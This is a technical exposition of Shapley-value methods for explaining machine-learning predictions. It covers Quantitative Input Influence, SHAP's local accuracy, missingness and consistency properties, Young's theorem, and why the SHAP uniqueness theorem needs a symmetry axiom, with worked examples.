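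In the "1 OR 1" example, the average result over the four possible inputs is 3/4. Knowing either value, or both, raises it to 1, so all three nonempty coalitions are worth 1/4. The interaction between the two values is 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 = −1/4, and each value gets 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko state all four classical axioms but interpret only three of them for explanations. Efficiency makes contributions easier to compare across predictions and models. In their view, efficiency, symmetry and dummy together ensure that any effect a feature has on the output shows up in the contributions. They do not defend additivity, which leaves a gap in the axiomatic argument because the other three axioms alone don't single out the Shapley value. Dividing each interaction equally, as they do, fills the gap, but this is a separate assumption about responsibility.

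They also made the method practical. To estimate one feature's contribution, their algorithm repeatedly draws a random ordering of the features and a random input. It gives the random input the explicand's values for every feature that precedes the chosen one in the ordering. It then runs the model twice, once with the explicand's value for the chosen feature and once with the random input's value. The average difference between the two outputs is an unbiased estimate of the contribution. In the worst case, about 65,000 draws per feature are enough to bring the error below 0.01 with 99% confidence, regardless of the number of features.

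The experiments covered eight kinds of classifier and 23 datasets, and mainly measured approximation error and running time. About a thousand draws per feature gave reasonably low errors on the synthetic data. Most explanations took less than a minute on a laptop, but one model with 279 features needed more than an hour.

The paper also gives individual examples. Logistic regression cannot learn a rule that depends on whether an odd number of features equal 1, so the method gave its inputs almost no credit. When a support vector machine found spurious patterns in random data, the contributions reflected them. The method thus explained what each model had learned, whether or not it was true. The paper reports that oncologists found explanations of predicted cancer recurrence very useful. None of these tests compared the Shapley value with another way of dividing the interactions.

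*Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2013) later extended the method to regression models and showed that, for additive models, its explanations agree with those commonly used for such models. In a controlled experiment with 122 participants, the explanations appeared to improve understanding of the model.

### Quantitative Input Influence

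In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, Datta, Sen and Zick (2016) were motivated by concerns about discrimination. They wanted to measure how much an automated decision depends on inputs such as gender when an outsider can run the system but not look inside it. In their method, an analyst first chooses a quantity of interest, which may be one person's classification, a group's approval rate or the difference between two groups' rates.

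The players are the inputs, and v(S) is the change in this quantity when the analyst replaces the inputs in S with random draws from the data and leaves the others unchanged. The analyst does not retrain the model. The coalition here contains the removed features, whereas in the usual game it contains the features that are present. This reversal does not affect the Shapley value, because a feature's contribution in any ordering of one game equals its contribution in the reverse ordering of the other. For a single person's prediction, the results are therefore the Shapley values under marginal removal.

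Their reason for studying sets of inputs resembles the "1 OR 1" example. Suppose a classifier accepts only people who are old and have a high income. A young person with a low income is still rejected if only one of these inputs changes. If half the population is old and half has a high income, independently of each other, randomising both inputs reverses the decision a quarter of the time, and the Shapley value gives each input 1/8. In census data, they found that for more than half of the 19,537 people examined, randomising any single input never changed the classification.

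Datta and colleagues accept symmetry, dummy and efficiency as natural conditions for influence. For one person's classification, efficiency makes the influences add up to the probability that a randomly drawn person would be classified differently. But they reject additivity because it would make every influence scale in proportion to the quantity of interest, which they find hard to justify.

This objection is weak. Efficiency already requires the total influence to scale by the same constant as the output, and changing a probability into a percentage should multiply each input's share by 100. The Shapley value also satisfies additivity whether or not additivity is one of the premises.

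They instead use Young's 1985 theorem, which derives the Shapley value from symmetry, efficiency and strong monotonicity. They motivate monotonicity with two loan applications. If gender consistently affects the first decision more than the second, the report on the first should give gender more influence. Monotonicity is easier to defend to an applicant than additivity because it concerns a comparison she might want to make.

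The authors trained classifiers on census data on income and survey data on young people's arrests, with and without gender as an input. For logistic regression on the arrest data, removing gender barely changed its correlation with the classifier's output, from 0.265 to 0.253, but reduced its measured influence from 0.135 to 0. The zero is guaranteed by construction, but the comparison shows that correlation cannot show which inputs a model uses.

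They also produced Shapley reports for individuals. One man was classified as low-income despite capital gains of more than $14,000, which is rare for people with such gains. The report attributed this mainly to his marital status, relationship and education, rather than to his ethnicity or country of origin, which he might have suspected. Another man was predicted to be arrested although he had no history of drug use or smoking. Race, age and gender had the most influence on that prediction. Each report took 7 to 9 seconds for three of the four kinds of classifier, and about 42 minutes for the fourth, a support vector machine.

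### What SHAP added

By 2016, researchers had applied the Shapley value to models in several different games:

| Work | Players | Value of a coalition | Retraining | Axioms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindeman, Merenda and Gold | predictors | R² | yes | none |
| Feldman | predictors | R² | yes | exclusion and conditions on orderings |
| Keinan and colleagues | network parts | performance after lesions | no | Shapley's |
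| Cohen, Dror and Ruppin | features | classifier accuracy | yes | Shapley's |
| Owen | inputs | explained output variance | no | Shapley's |
| Štrumbelj and Kononenko | feature values | change in one prediction | no | Shapley's |
| Datta and colleagues | inputs | change after randomising | no | Young's |

The last two rows already contain much of what people now associate with SHAP: Shapley values for one prediction of any model, a sampling algorithm and a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee acknowledge in their 2017 paper that the properties they require were already known from the earlier Shapley methods. Their account of those methods is slightly misleading, because it says that Lipovetsky and Conklin's regression values compare the predictions of retrained models on the current input. The 2009 method from Ljubljana does this, but Lipovetsky and Conklin decomposed R², as *Feature-Specific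 Coefficients of Determination in Tree Ensembles* (2024) also reports.

Lundberg and Lee's new contributions included a common framework, a class of explanations that assign each feature a number and add up the numbers of the features present. The class includes the three Shapley methods they discuss and three others that came from different ideas: LIME, which fits a simple model near the input being explained, and DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which trace a neural network's output back to its inputs.

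They also found a faster way to estimate the attributions. Kernel SHAP evaluates the model on many coalitions and fits a weighted linear regression to the results, with weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. With three features, all coalitions of one or two features get the same weight. In the game with the attributions 6, 4 and 2, those six coalitions are worth 2, 0, 0, 6, 2 and 0. Among all sets of three coefficients that add up to 12, the best fit to these values is exactly 6, 4 and 2. Kernel SHAP estimates all the attributions together and needs fewer model runs than sampling orderings to reach similar accuracy.

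The most ambitious addition in the 2017 SHAP paper was the claim that the uniqueness theorem covers all additive feature attribution methods, so any that do not produce Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016) had made an earlier version of the argument from Young's theorem, with efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity as assumptions. The 2017 paper dropped symmetry, arguing that it was redundant.

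## Local accuracy, missingness and consistency in SHAP

Lundberg and Lee treat an explanation as a much simpler model that imitates the original model around one prediction. They require it to have three properties. Local accuracy and consistency are classical axioms under new names, while missingness deals with a complication that arises only when a feature can be missing from the input being explained.

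### Explanations as linear models

The simpler model takes a list z′ of n zeros and ones, called a simplified input, in which 1 means that a feature is present and 0 that it is absent. An additive feature attribution method is any method whose explanation has this form:

g(z′) = φ_0 + Σ φ_i·z′_i

Here φ_i is the attribution of feature i, and φ_0 is a constant.

A mapping h_x converts a simplified input into an input the original model can process. The mapping is specific to the explicand x. The simplified input x′ represents x, so h_x(x′) = x. For a text model that counts words, h_x restores a word's original count where z′ has a 1 and sets it to 0 elsewhere. For images, LIME keeps a patch of pixels where z′ has a 1 and otherwise replaces it with an average of its neighbours. Because h_x already contains the explicand, x′ can be very short. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous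 proofs for Shapley explanations*, describes an image of 256 by 256 pixels whose simplified input has four digits, one for each quarter.

Running the model on the mapped input gives f_x(z′) = f(h_x(z′)). This function is a game in the sense used so far, where each list of zeros and ones is a coalition and h_x acts as the removal rule. Under SHAP's conditional removal, f_x(z′) is an average output.

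A linear g usually can't match the game for every coalition. In the worked example with attributions 6, 4 and 2, matching the empty coalition and the three single features would require φ_0 = 0 and attributions of 2, 0 and 0. The explanation would then give 2 for the full set, but the game's value there is 12. Choosing which linear model to report therefore requires further conditions.

### The three properties

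Lundberg and Lee state the following conditions, where z′ \ i means z′ with its entry for feature i set to 0:

- Local accuracy: f(x) = g(x′) = φ_0 + Σ φ_i·x′_i.
- Missingness: if x′_i = 0, then φ_i = 0.
- Consistency: for any two models f and f*, if f*_x(z′) − f*_x(z′ \ i) ≥ f_x(z′) − f_x(z′ \ i) for every z′, then φ_i(f*, x) ≥ φ_i(f, x).

Local accuracy is the efficiency axiom, provided that φ_0 is the model's output with no features present, f_x(∅). The property as printed does not specify φ_0, so a method could put the whole prediction into φ_0, give every feature 0, and still satisfy all three conditions. Lundberg and Lee clearly intend φ_0 to be f_x(∅), because Kernel SHAP forces the two to be equal, and van Batenburg writes this requirement into the property.

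Consistency is strong monotonicity. The differences in the condition are the marginal contributions of feature i. If none of them decreases when one model replaces another, with the explicand and the mapping held fixed, the attribution of i must not decrease either.

Missingness has no counterpart among the classical axioms. Suppose a text model has a vocabulary of 10,000 words and the explicand is a review that contains 40 of them. The other 9,960 words have x′_i = 0. Local accuracy multiplies each attribution by x′_i, so a method could give an absent word an attribution of 1,000 without changing g(x′). Missingness rules this out. For an ordinary table row with no gaps, every x′_i is 1 and the property has no effect. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) calls it a trivial property that all previous explanation methods satisfy.

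Missingness and the dummy axiom both give some features zero, but they apply to different features. The dummy axiom covers features that are present but that the model ignores, such as x4 in the extended worked example. The explicand has a value for x4, so x′_4 = 1 and missingness does not apply. Equal split satisfies missingness but violates the dummy axiom.

A missing feature also needn't be a dummy. Van Batenburg considers two features, of which only the first is present in x′. The value f_x is 0 with neither feature, 1 with either one alone and 2 with both. If both features are players, they are symmetric and should get equal attributions. But missingness gives the second feature 0, and local accuracy then gives the first feature 1, because the prediction at the explicand is 1. Letting only the features with x′_i = 1 be players removes the conflict. Missingness therefore only keeps absent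 features out of the game, and doesn't determine how much credit each of the others gets.

### Young's theorem

The three properties don't include dummy or additivity, so Shapley's original theorem doesn't directly cover these three. Lundberg and Lee rely instead on H. Peyton Young's 1985 theorem, as Datta and colleagues had done. Young had already given a full proof in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (1982) that the Shapley value is the only symmetric, efficient and strongly monotonic rule.

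Strong monotonicity is stricter than a condition Nimrod Megiddo had proposed earlier, which requires that nobody's share fall when v(N) rises and every other coalition keeps its value. Equal split satisfies Megiddo's condition, because each share is v(N)/n, but it isn't strongly monotonic. Suppose the explicand is (1, 1) and removed features are set to a baseline of zero. If the model changes from x1 to 2·x1 − 5·x2, the marginal contributions of x1 rise from 1 to 2, but its equal share falls from 0.5 to −1.5.

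The Shapley value is strongly monotonic because it averages marginal contributions with positive weights. The harder half of the proof shows that no other rule meets the three conditions. It starts from marginality, the property that a feature with the same marginal contributions in two games gets the same attribution in both. Marginality follows from strong monotonicity because the condition applies in both directions when the contributions are equal.

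The dummy axiom follows from symmetry, efficiency and marginality. In a game where every coalition is worth 0, all features are symmetric, so they get equal amounts. Efficiency requires those amounts to add up to 0, so each feature gets 0. A dummy feature in any other game has the same marginal contributions as it does in the zero game, all of them 0, so by marginality it also gets 0.

As in the proof of Shapley's theorem, every game is a sum of pieces c·u_T, where u_T is a unanimity game. The rest of the proof is by induction on the number of pieces. A game with no pieces is the zero game, the case already proved. Suppose that the rule agrees with the Shapley value on every game with at most k pieces, and let v have k + 1 pieces.

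1. Take a feature i that is outside the set T of at least one piece. Delete every piece whose set does not contain i. Since i is a dummy in the deleted pieces, its marginal contributions do not change, and by marginality neither does its attribution. The smaller game has at most k pieces, so i gets its Shapley value there, and this is also its Shapley value in v.
2. The remaining features belong to every piece. Any coalition that lacks one of them is worth 0, so they are all symmetric and get equal amounts. Efficiency says what those amounts add up to, namely v(N) minus the attributions from step 1. The Shapley value meets the same requirements, so it gives the same numbers.

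In the worked example, v = 2·u_{1} + 4·u_{1,2} + 6·u_{1,2,3}. Feature x3 belongs only to the last piece, so it gets what it would get in 6·u_{1,2,3} alone, which is 2. Feature x2 belongs only to the last two pieces, so it gets what it would get in the game made of those two. In that game, x3 again gets 2, and x1 and x2 split the other 8 equally because they are symmetric, so x2 gets 4. Feature x1 belongs to every piece and gets the remaining 12 − 4 − 2 = 6. The argument does not use additivity, which would allow it to add attributions from different games.

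Young's own version is slightly more complicated because he, like Shapley, worked with superadditive games, and deleting a piece could take a game out of that class. He therefore wrote each game as a fully symmetric game minus some unanimity games, and did the induction on the number of subtracted terms. Deleting a subtracted term adds a unanimity game back, which keeps the game superadditive. In the worked example, the symmetric game is worth 24 and gives 8 to each feature. The subtracted terms are 2·u_{2}, 2·u_{3}, 4·u_{1,3} and 4·u_{2,3}. Subtracting each feature's shares of these terms leaves 6, 4 and 2 for features 1, 2 and 3.

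### What replaces additivity

Young noticed that his proof uses only marginality, not the full strength of monotonicity. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) states the theorem in both forms and quotes his description of marginality as a kind of independence condition. The distinction affects how persuasive the axioms are. It is easy to agree that a feature's attribution should not fall when the model relies on it more. It is less obvious that the attribution should depend only on the feature's own marginal contributions, as marginality requires.

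Marginality takes the place of additivity here. Young points out that dummy and linearity together imply marginality. If i has the same marginal contributions in v and w, it is a dummy in v − w and gets 0 there, so linearity gives it equal attributions in v and w. He considers marginality much weaker than those two axioms combined and only slightly stronger than dummy alone. This seems to understate the difference between marginality and dummy, since strengthening dummy to marginality excludes every rival rule. For instance, splitting the total equally among the non-dummy features satisfies dummy but not marginality. This rule assigns 4 units to x3 in the worked example and 2 units in 6·u_{1,2,3}, although x3 has the same marginal contributions in both games.

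*Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (Pintér, 2008) gives a different proof, which moves from game to game until all players are symmetric. In one example, each of three players is worth nothing alone, the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} are worth 3, 1 and 2, and all three players together are worth 3. To find player 2's share, Pintér changes the value of {1,3} to 2 and the value of the full set to 4. This keeps player 2's marginal contributions the same and makes players 1 and 2 symmetric. He then changes {1,2} to 2 and the full set to 3, which keeps player 3's marginal contributions the same and makes all three players symmetric, with 1 unit each. Working backwards, player 3 also gets 1 in the middle game, where players 1 and 2 share the other 3 units equally, so player 2 gets 1.5 in the original game.

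This method also shows that Young's theorem holds on some smaller classes of games. One is the class of strictly monotone games, where adding a player always raises a coalition's value. Shapley's axioms don't determine a unique rule on that class. No strictly monotone game has a dummy, so the dummy axiom never applies, and splitting the total equally satisfies the other three. A scoring model in which every feature of the explicand adds points, whatever else is present, produces such a game. For models like this, marginality yields a uniqueness result that dummy and additivity cannot.

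### Theorem 1 and the inference from it

Lundberg and Lee state in Theorem 1 that, for a given mapping h_x, only one explanation of the additive form satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency, and that its attributions are Shapley values. They derive this from Young's theorem, adding missingness to fit the additive form and omitting symmetry because they claim it is redundant. Van Batenburg disproves the redundancy claim with a counterexample.

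The printed formula is also wrong, though this is easier to fix. It gives f_x(z′) − f_x(z′ \ i) the weight |z′|!(n − |z′| − 1)!/n!, where |z′| is the number of ones in z′. This is the classical weight for a coalition that does not yet include i, but here z′ already includes it. When z′ includes all n features, the formula requires (−1)!, which is undefined. In van Batenburg's example with three features, one of them missing, the formula gives each of the two present features 1/2, when their attributions should sum to 2. The correct weight is (|z′| − 1)!(m − |z′|)!/m!, where m is the number of features present in the explicand, and it gives each of the two features 1. The error doesn't affect the argument for Shapley values, and later SHAP papers print the classical formula.

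Lundberg and Lee infer from the theorem that other additive methods must violate one of the properties whenever their attributions differ from Shapley values. DeepLIFT satisfies local accuracy and missingness, so they conclude that it violates consistency. They then replace DeepLIFT's hand-chosen rules for parts of the network with Shapley values for those parts, and call the result Deep SHAP.

The inference fails without a symmetry assumption, because a method could satisfy all three properties and still treat interchangeable features differently. Even with symmetry, the inference applies only to methods that share a mapping, so disagreement between methods with different removal rules isn't evidence that either one breaks a property.

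### What consistency rules out

Consistency excludes some popular methods. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) shows this with two small decision trees that compute a score from two symptoms. Model A gives 80 to a patient with both fever and cough and 0 to everyone else. Model B does the same but adds 10 whenever the patient has a cough. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common in the data. Model A's tree splits on fever first, while Model B's splits on cough first because cough now matters more.

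The table below shows four of the importance measures they compared. The split count is the number of times a tree splits on a feature. Gain is the total reduction in prediction error from a feature's splits. The Saabas method follows one patient down the tree and credits each split with the change in the average output. The last two rows explain the prediction for a patient with both symptoms.

| Measure | Fever in A | Cough in A | Fever in B | Cough in B |
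|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split count | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Gain | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
| Saabas | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| SHAP | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |

The gain figures use mean squared error, on the assumption that the data match the trees perfectly, as in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). In Model A the error is 1,200 before any split, 800 after the split on fever and 0 after the splits on cough. In Model B it is 1,425 before any split, 800 after the split on cough and 0 at the end.

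In Model A, the average output goes from 20 to 40 after the tree checks fever, then to 80 after it checks cough, so the Saabas method gives cough a credit of 40. In Model B, the average goes from 25 to 50 after cough, then to 90 after fever, so cough's credit falls to 25. This drop violates consistency because cough's marginal contributions are larger in Model B. They rise from 20 to 25 on its own and from 40 to 45 after fever. Fever's marginal contributions are 20 and 40 in both models, so SHAP gives it 30 in both, while the Saabas method doubles its credit from 20 to 40.

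Gain describes a whole dataset, so the SHAP property doesn't literally apply to it, but the same test can be applied using a game whose value is the reduction in error. In that game, cough's marginal contributions rise from 400 and 800 to 625 and 1,025, while its gain falls from 800 to 625.

The tree methods are inconsistent because the order in which they credit features depends on the model, so a change that makes cough more important also moves it to a position where it gets less credit. Lundberg and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the use of a single ordering, which is not quite right. If fever were credited first and cough second in both models, cough would get 40 in Model A and 45 in Model B, as consistency requires.

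They also say that inconsistency makes it impossible to compare features within a model, and point out that the Saabas method ranks fever above cough in Model B. But consistency compares one feature across two models, so ranking two features in the same model also requires symmetry. If the tree always split on fever first, the Saabas method would be consistent, but it would still give 20 to fever and 40 to cough in Model A, where the two symptoms play identical roles.

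The effect gets worse in deeper trees. Suppose a model outputs 80 only when three independent yes-or-no features, each as likely to be yes as no, are all yes, and outputs 0 otherwise. Its average output is 10, which rises to 20, 40 and then 80 as the tree splits on each feature and the answer is yes. The Saabas method credits the features with 10, 20 and 40, in the order of the splits, although all three play the same role in the model. Lundberg and colleagues find this particularly troubling because tree-building algorithms tend to split on the most important features first. They prove that the bias disappears for yes-or-no features in an infinite collection of fully grown random trees, since every ordering then occurs equally often. Real collections are finite and not random, so the guarantee of consistency requires exact SHAP values. Their algorithm for trees computes these in polynomial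 time, whereas the general formula needs a sum over all subsets of features.

### Why LIME gives different numbers

LIME, like Kernel SHAP, fits its explanation by weighted regression. It looks for the g that minimises the squared difference between g(z′) and f_x(z′), weighted by a kernel function π(z′), plus a penalty on complicated explanations. LIME's default kernel gives most weight to inputs close to the explicand, meaning those with few features removed.

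For Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee dropped the penalty and derived this kernel:

π(z′) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |z′|)·|z′|·(n − |z′|)]

C(n, |z′|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The kernel is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, which forces g to match the game at both and so guarantees local accuracy. It is also symmetric in size: with ten features, a coalition of one gets a weight of 0.1, the same as a coalition of nine and 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. The kernel therefore does not weight coalitions by their closeness to the explicand, although LIME was based on weighting by closeness.

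A simplified version of LIME's kernel shows the difference in the worked example. The full coalition has weight 1, and the weight halves for each feature removed. Without a penalty, which would change the numbers, the best-fitting attributions are about 7.33, 5.33 and 2.67, with a constant of −5.33. The explanation gives 10 at the explicand, where the model gives 12, so it violates local accuracy. It satisfies consistency because the attributions are still positively weighted averages of marginal contributions.

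The gap between LIME and Shapley values can be large in practice. In their 2016 paper, Lundberg and Lee ran the open-source version of LIME on a decision tree that used all ten features. For some effects, LIME and the Shapley values had opposite signs.

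## Why the SHAP uniqueness theorem needs the symmetry axiom

According to Lundberg and Lee's Theorem 1, only the Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. A simple rule shows that this is false. For every model, it adds 5 to the Shapley value of x4 and subtracts 5 from that of x1. In the extended worked example, the model ignores x4 and the Shapley values are 6, 4, 2 and 0, so the rule's attributions are 1, 4, 2 and 5.

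This rule has all three properties. The two adjustments cancel, so the attributions still add up to 12. Missingness has no effect here because all four features are present. If an explicand lacks x1 or x4, the rule can leave the Shapley values unchanged. Consistency compares one feature's attributions under two models, and adding the same constant to both doesn't change which is larger.

Yet x4 gets more credit than any other feature for a prediction it does not affect. x1 would get −5 and x4 would get 5 even if the model always output 7. Young's proof needs symmetry to derive the dummy axiom, so a list of properties without symmetry doesn't guarantee that an unused feature gets zero credit.

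### The faulty step

In a supplement to their 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee defend dropping symmetry by arguing that consistency implies it. Aaron Fisher, in *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, and van Batenburg both trace the error in this argument to the step that relies on swapping two features to reach equation 9.

If features i and j are symmetric in a game, swapping their names leaves the game unchanged. Consistency compares feature i before the swap with feature i after it, so it implies only that i gets the same attribution in two identical games. To conclude that i and j get equal attributions, the proof must also assume that swapping two features' names swaps their attributions. The rule above violates this assumption because it adds 5 to whichever feature is named x4.

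The hidden assumption is anonymity, the version of symmetry in Shapley's 1953 paper. Fisher notes that it is stronger than the symmetry axiom. For example, a rule for two features satisfies symmetry if it splits the total equally when they are symmetric and otherwise credits each with the value it adds when x1 is added first and x2 second. If x1 alone is worth 1, x2 alone is worth 0 and the pair is worth 4, the rule gives 1 to x1 and 3 to x2. If the features swap names, anonymity requires 3 for x1 and 1 for x2, but the rule gives 0 to x1 and 4 to x2.

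Van Batenburg proves that symmetry and anonymity are equivalent for strongly monotonic rules, so adding either one makes the uniqueness claim true for games in which every feature is present.

### Unequal weights on orderings

A fixed ordering of the features is a more natural counterexample than the constant adjustment. Sundararajan and Najmi use the model x1·x2·x3 with the explicand (1, 1, 1). The features are independent, and each equals 1 with a small probability and 0 otherwise. Shapley values give each feature about 1/3. Crediting the features in the order x1, x2, x3 gives about 0, 0 and 1, because the average output stays close to 0 until the last feature is known. If the probability is 0.01, the exact amounts are 0.000099, 0.0099 and 0.99.

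Van Batenburg gives a smaller case with two features, each worth 1 alone and together worth 3. His rule removes the features in a fixed order and credits each with the resulting drop in value. Removing x1 first lowers the value from 3 to 1, and removing x2 then lowers it to 0. So x1 gets 2 and x2 gets 1, although the features are symmetric and each has a Shapley value of 1.5.

Any fixed ordering of the features gives attributions with the three properties. The marginal contributions along the ordering add up to the right total. Each attribution is a single marginal contribution, so if none of a feature's marginal contributions falls when the model changes, its attribution doesn't fall either.

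Fisher extends the argument to any weighted average over orderings with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The attributions from each ordering satisfy local accuracy and consistency, and averaging preserves both properties. The Shapley value is the average with equal weights.

His main example is a health-care worker who has no dry cough, has a fever and tests positive for COVID-19 on a nasal swab. In his made-up numbers, the predicted probability of infection is 0.10 with no information and 0.98 with all three facts. The absence of a cough alone gives 0.05, fever alone 0.20 and the swab alone 0.96. Fever and no cough give 0.15, the swab and no cough give 0.93, and fever and the swab give 0.99. The table shows how three choices of weights divide the increase of 0.88 among the three facts.

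| Weights | No cough | Fever | Positive swab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on all six orderings | −0.033 | 0.072 | 0.842 |
| Equal weight on the two orderings with the swab last | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Equal weight on the two orderings with the swab first | −0.02 | 0.04 | 0.86 |

Game theorists call rules of this kind random-order values. The weighted Shapley value that gave 5, 3 and 4 in the earlier example is also one. Robert Weber proved in 1988 that random-order values are exactly the rules that satisfy efficiency, dummy, linearity and the condition that no attribution is negative if adding a feature never lowers any coalition's value. Without this last condition, some of the weights could be negative. Adding symmetry to Weber's list leaves only the Shapley value.

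### Solutions that are not weighted orderings

Fisher leaves open whether every rule that satisfies the conditions of Theorem 1 is a random-order value, meaning a weighted average over orderings. The constant adjustment is a counterexample, because it can give a nonzero attribution to a feature that changes no coalition's value, and a random-order value always gives such a feature zero. Even with the dummy axiom added, some rules that satisfy the conditions are not random-order values.

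Consider a game with two features in which the empty coalition is worth 0. Their interaction is I = v(12) − v(1) − v(2), the amount by which the pair's value exceeds the sum of the separate values. The following rule satisfies local accuracy, consistency and dummy:

φ_1 = v(1) + min(I, 0)

φ_2 = v(2) + max(I, 0)

The two attributions add up to v(1) + v(2) + I, which is v(12). Feature x1 contributes v(1) if it is added first and v(1) + I if it is added second, so the rule always gives x1 the smaller of its two marginal contributions. It gives x2 the larger of its two. If neither of a feature's marginal contributions decreases, neither the smaller nor the larger can decrease, so the rule is consistent. A dummy feature's marginal contributions are both 0, so it gets 0.

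No fixed weights on the orderings reproduce this rule. When each feature is worth 1 alone and the pair is worth 3, I is 1 and x1 gets 1, which requires all the weight to be on the ordering with x1 first. If the pair is worth 1 instead, I is −1 and x1 gets 0, which requires all the weight to be on the ordering with x1 second. The rule extends to any number of features by having the others arrive first, in a fixed order, and the last two share the remaining value as before.

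For two features, it's possible to find every solution. Consistency implies that x1's attribution depends only on its own marginal contributions, and therefore on v(1) and I. In the same way, x2's attribution depends only on v(2) and I. Since the two must add up to v(1) + v(2) + I, they have to take this form, where g is some function of the interaction:

φ_1 = v(1) + g(I)

φ_2 = v(2) + I − g(I)

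Consistency also requires that g never falls when I rises and never rises by more than I does. Any g that meets these two conditions gives a valid rule.

| g(I) | Rule |
|---|---|
| I/2 | Shapley value |
| q·I, with q between 0 and 1 | weighted orderings, with weight q on the one where x1 comes second |
| I/2 + 5 | Shapley value with 5 units moved from x2 to x1 |
| min(I, 0) | smaller contribution for x1, larger for x2 |

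The symmetry axiom rules out every row except the first. For any value of I, there is a game with interaction I in which the two features have the same value on their own. Symmetry requires their attributions to be equal in that game, so g(I) = I − g(I), which gives g(I) = I/2.

Linearity is a real restriction in Weber's theorem. The min and max rule violates it. Adding the games with interactions 1 and −1 produces a game with no interaction, in which the rule gives each feature 2, but its attributions for the two separate games add up to 1 and 3. Khmelnitskaya (1999), in *Marginalist and efficient values for TU games*, claimed that efficiency, dummy, marginality and a monotonicity condition single out the random-order values without assuming linearity, which suggested a different answer to Fisher's question. She withdrew this result in a 2009 erratum because one of the paper's own examples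 was a counterexample.

Symmetry therefore has a larger role in Young's theorem than in Shapley's. Shapley's list includes dummy and linearity as separate axioms, so they still apply without symmetry. Young's axioms imply these two properties only with the help of symmetry, so dropping it means they are no longer guaranteed.

### The corrected theorem

Van Batenburg restores uniqueness by adding symmetry and limiting two of the conditions to features that are present in the explicand:

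- Restricted symmetry: if two present features add the same value to every coalition of other present features, they get equal attributions.
- Restricted consistency: if none of a feature's marginal contributions to coalitions of present features falls when the model changes, its attribution doesn't fall.

Together with local accuracy and missingness, these conditions allow exactly one explanation for a given mapping. It gives missing features zero and present features their Shapley values in the game played by the present features alone. His formula also corrects the misprint in equation 8 of the 2017 paper, which, according to Fisher, the SHAP authors acknowledge in their errata.

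Symmetry must be restricted because the unrestricted axiom can conflict with missingness, as in the earlier example of a missing feature that isn't a dummy. Van Batenburg restricts consistency because he finds it illogical for coalitions with missing features to affect the condition when those features are supposed to be irrelevant.

This second restriction is sensible but not needed for uniqueness. Young's induction compares only games in which a feature has the same marginal contributions to every coalition, including those with missing features, so the original consistency property is enough if symmetry is restricted. For a table row with no missing values, neither restriction has any effect and the corrected theorem reduces to Young's.

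Van Batenburg's proof turns games back into models by assuming that the mapping converts each coalition into a single input, as baseline removal does. The proof therefore does not cover SHAP's conditional removal, where a coalition's value is an average over many inputs. Fisher states the conditions in terms of coalition values and does not require each value to come from one run of the model, so Young's theorem applies whichever removal rule produced the game.

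### What symmetry excludes

Correcting the theorem doesn't change any exact SHAP value, because Shapley values satisfy symmetry whether or not the theorem lists it. But omitting symmetry can make a fault harder to notice. Sundararajan and Najmi examine Deep SHAP, which applies Shapley values to separate parts of a neural network. Suppose the network computes x1·x2·x3 by multiplying x1 and x2, then multiplying the result by x3. With an explicand of ones and a baseline of zeros, Deep SHAP gives x3 half the credit and x1 and x2 a quarter each. These attributions add up to 1, as local accuracy requires, but they violate symmetry, which requires 1/3 each because the features play identical roles in the function.

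The correction also means that anyone who defends SHAP by its axioms has to defend symmetry. Fisher argues that equal treatment is not always appropriate, and gives the example of a doctor who uses a physical exam and an X-ray to diagnose a broken arm. The exam almost always comes first, when it can change the doctor's estimate a great deal, but it may add nothing once the X-ray is available.

Suppose the estimated probability of a fracture is 0.3 at the start, 0.6 after a positive exam, and 0.9 after a positive X-ray, with or without the exam. Doctors usually do the exam first, and in that order the exam and the X-ray each raise the estimate by 0.3. In the reverse order, the X-ray raises it by 0.6 and the exam adds nothing. SHAP averages the two orders and gives 0.15 to the exam and 0.45 to the X-ray, so the exam gets half the credit it would get in the usual order alone.

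The two tests aren't symmetric in this game, so the symmetry axiom doesn't directly require them to get equal credit. It affects their credit through games in which the two tests are equally informative. Symmetry requires equal credit there, and a rule that uses the same weights in every game can give the tests equal credit only by weighting the two orders equally. The same weights then apply to the real exam and X-ray, even though these tests aren't interchangeable.

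Fisher also questions whether the usual defence of symmetry carries over from game theory. If some workers cost more to recruit than others, an accountant can subtract the cost from what the team earns, and the order of recruitment no longer seems important. But the cost of an X-ray is in dollars and the prediction is a probability, so one can't be subtracted from the other in the same way. Doctors often collect information in an order that reflects its cost.

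This is a good argument for someone who wants to know how much each test usually changes a doctor's estimate. If the analyst weights each ordering by how often it occurs, each attribution is the average change the test produces in practice. The argument is less persuasive for someone who wants to know how the model combines its inputs, since the price of an X-ray is a fact about the clinic and not the model. Fisher himself regards equal weights as a reasonable default for tasks such as debugging.

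Knowledge about causes can also justify unequal weights. Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye and colleagues proposed in 2019, use only orderings that agree with a known causal order, and some versions of causal Shapley values do the same. Symmetry rules out using this knowledge because it requires equal attributions for two features that have the same effect on every coalition, even if one causes the other.

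Choosing weights also gives the analyst more control over the result. In the worked example, x3 can receive anything from 0 to 6 units depending on the orderings, so a company that wanted to play down a sensitive feature could choose weights that give the feature no credit. A hospital's records of when each test took place would limit this freedom. A causal graph would too, but only if the people receiving the explanation have reason to trust the graph.

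## Which axioms hold for the model and not only for the game

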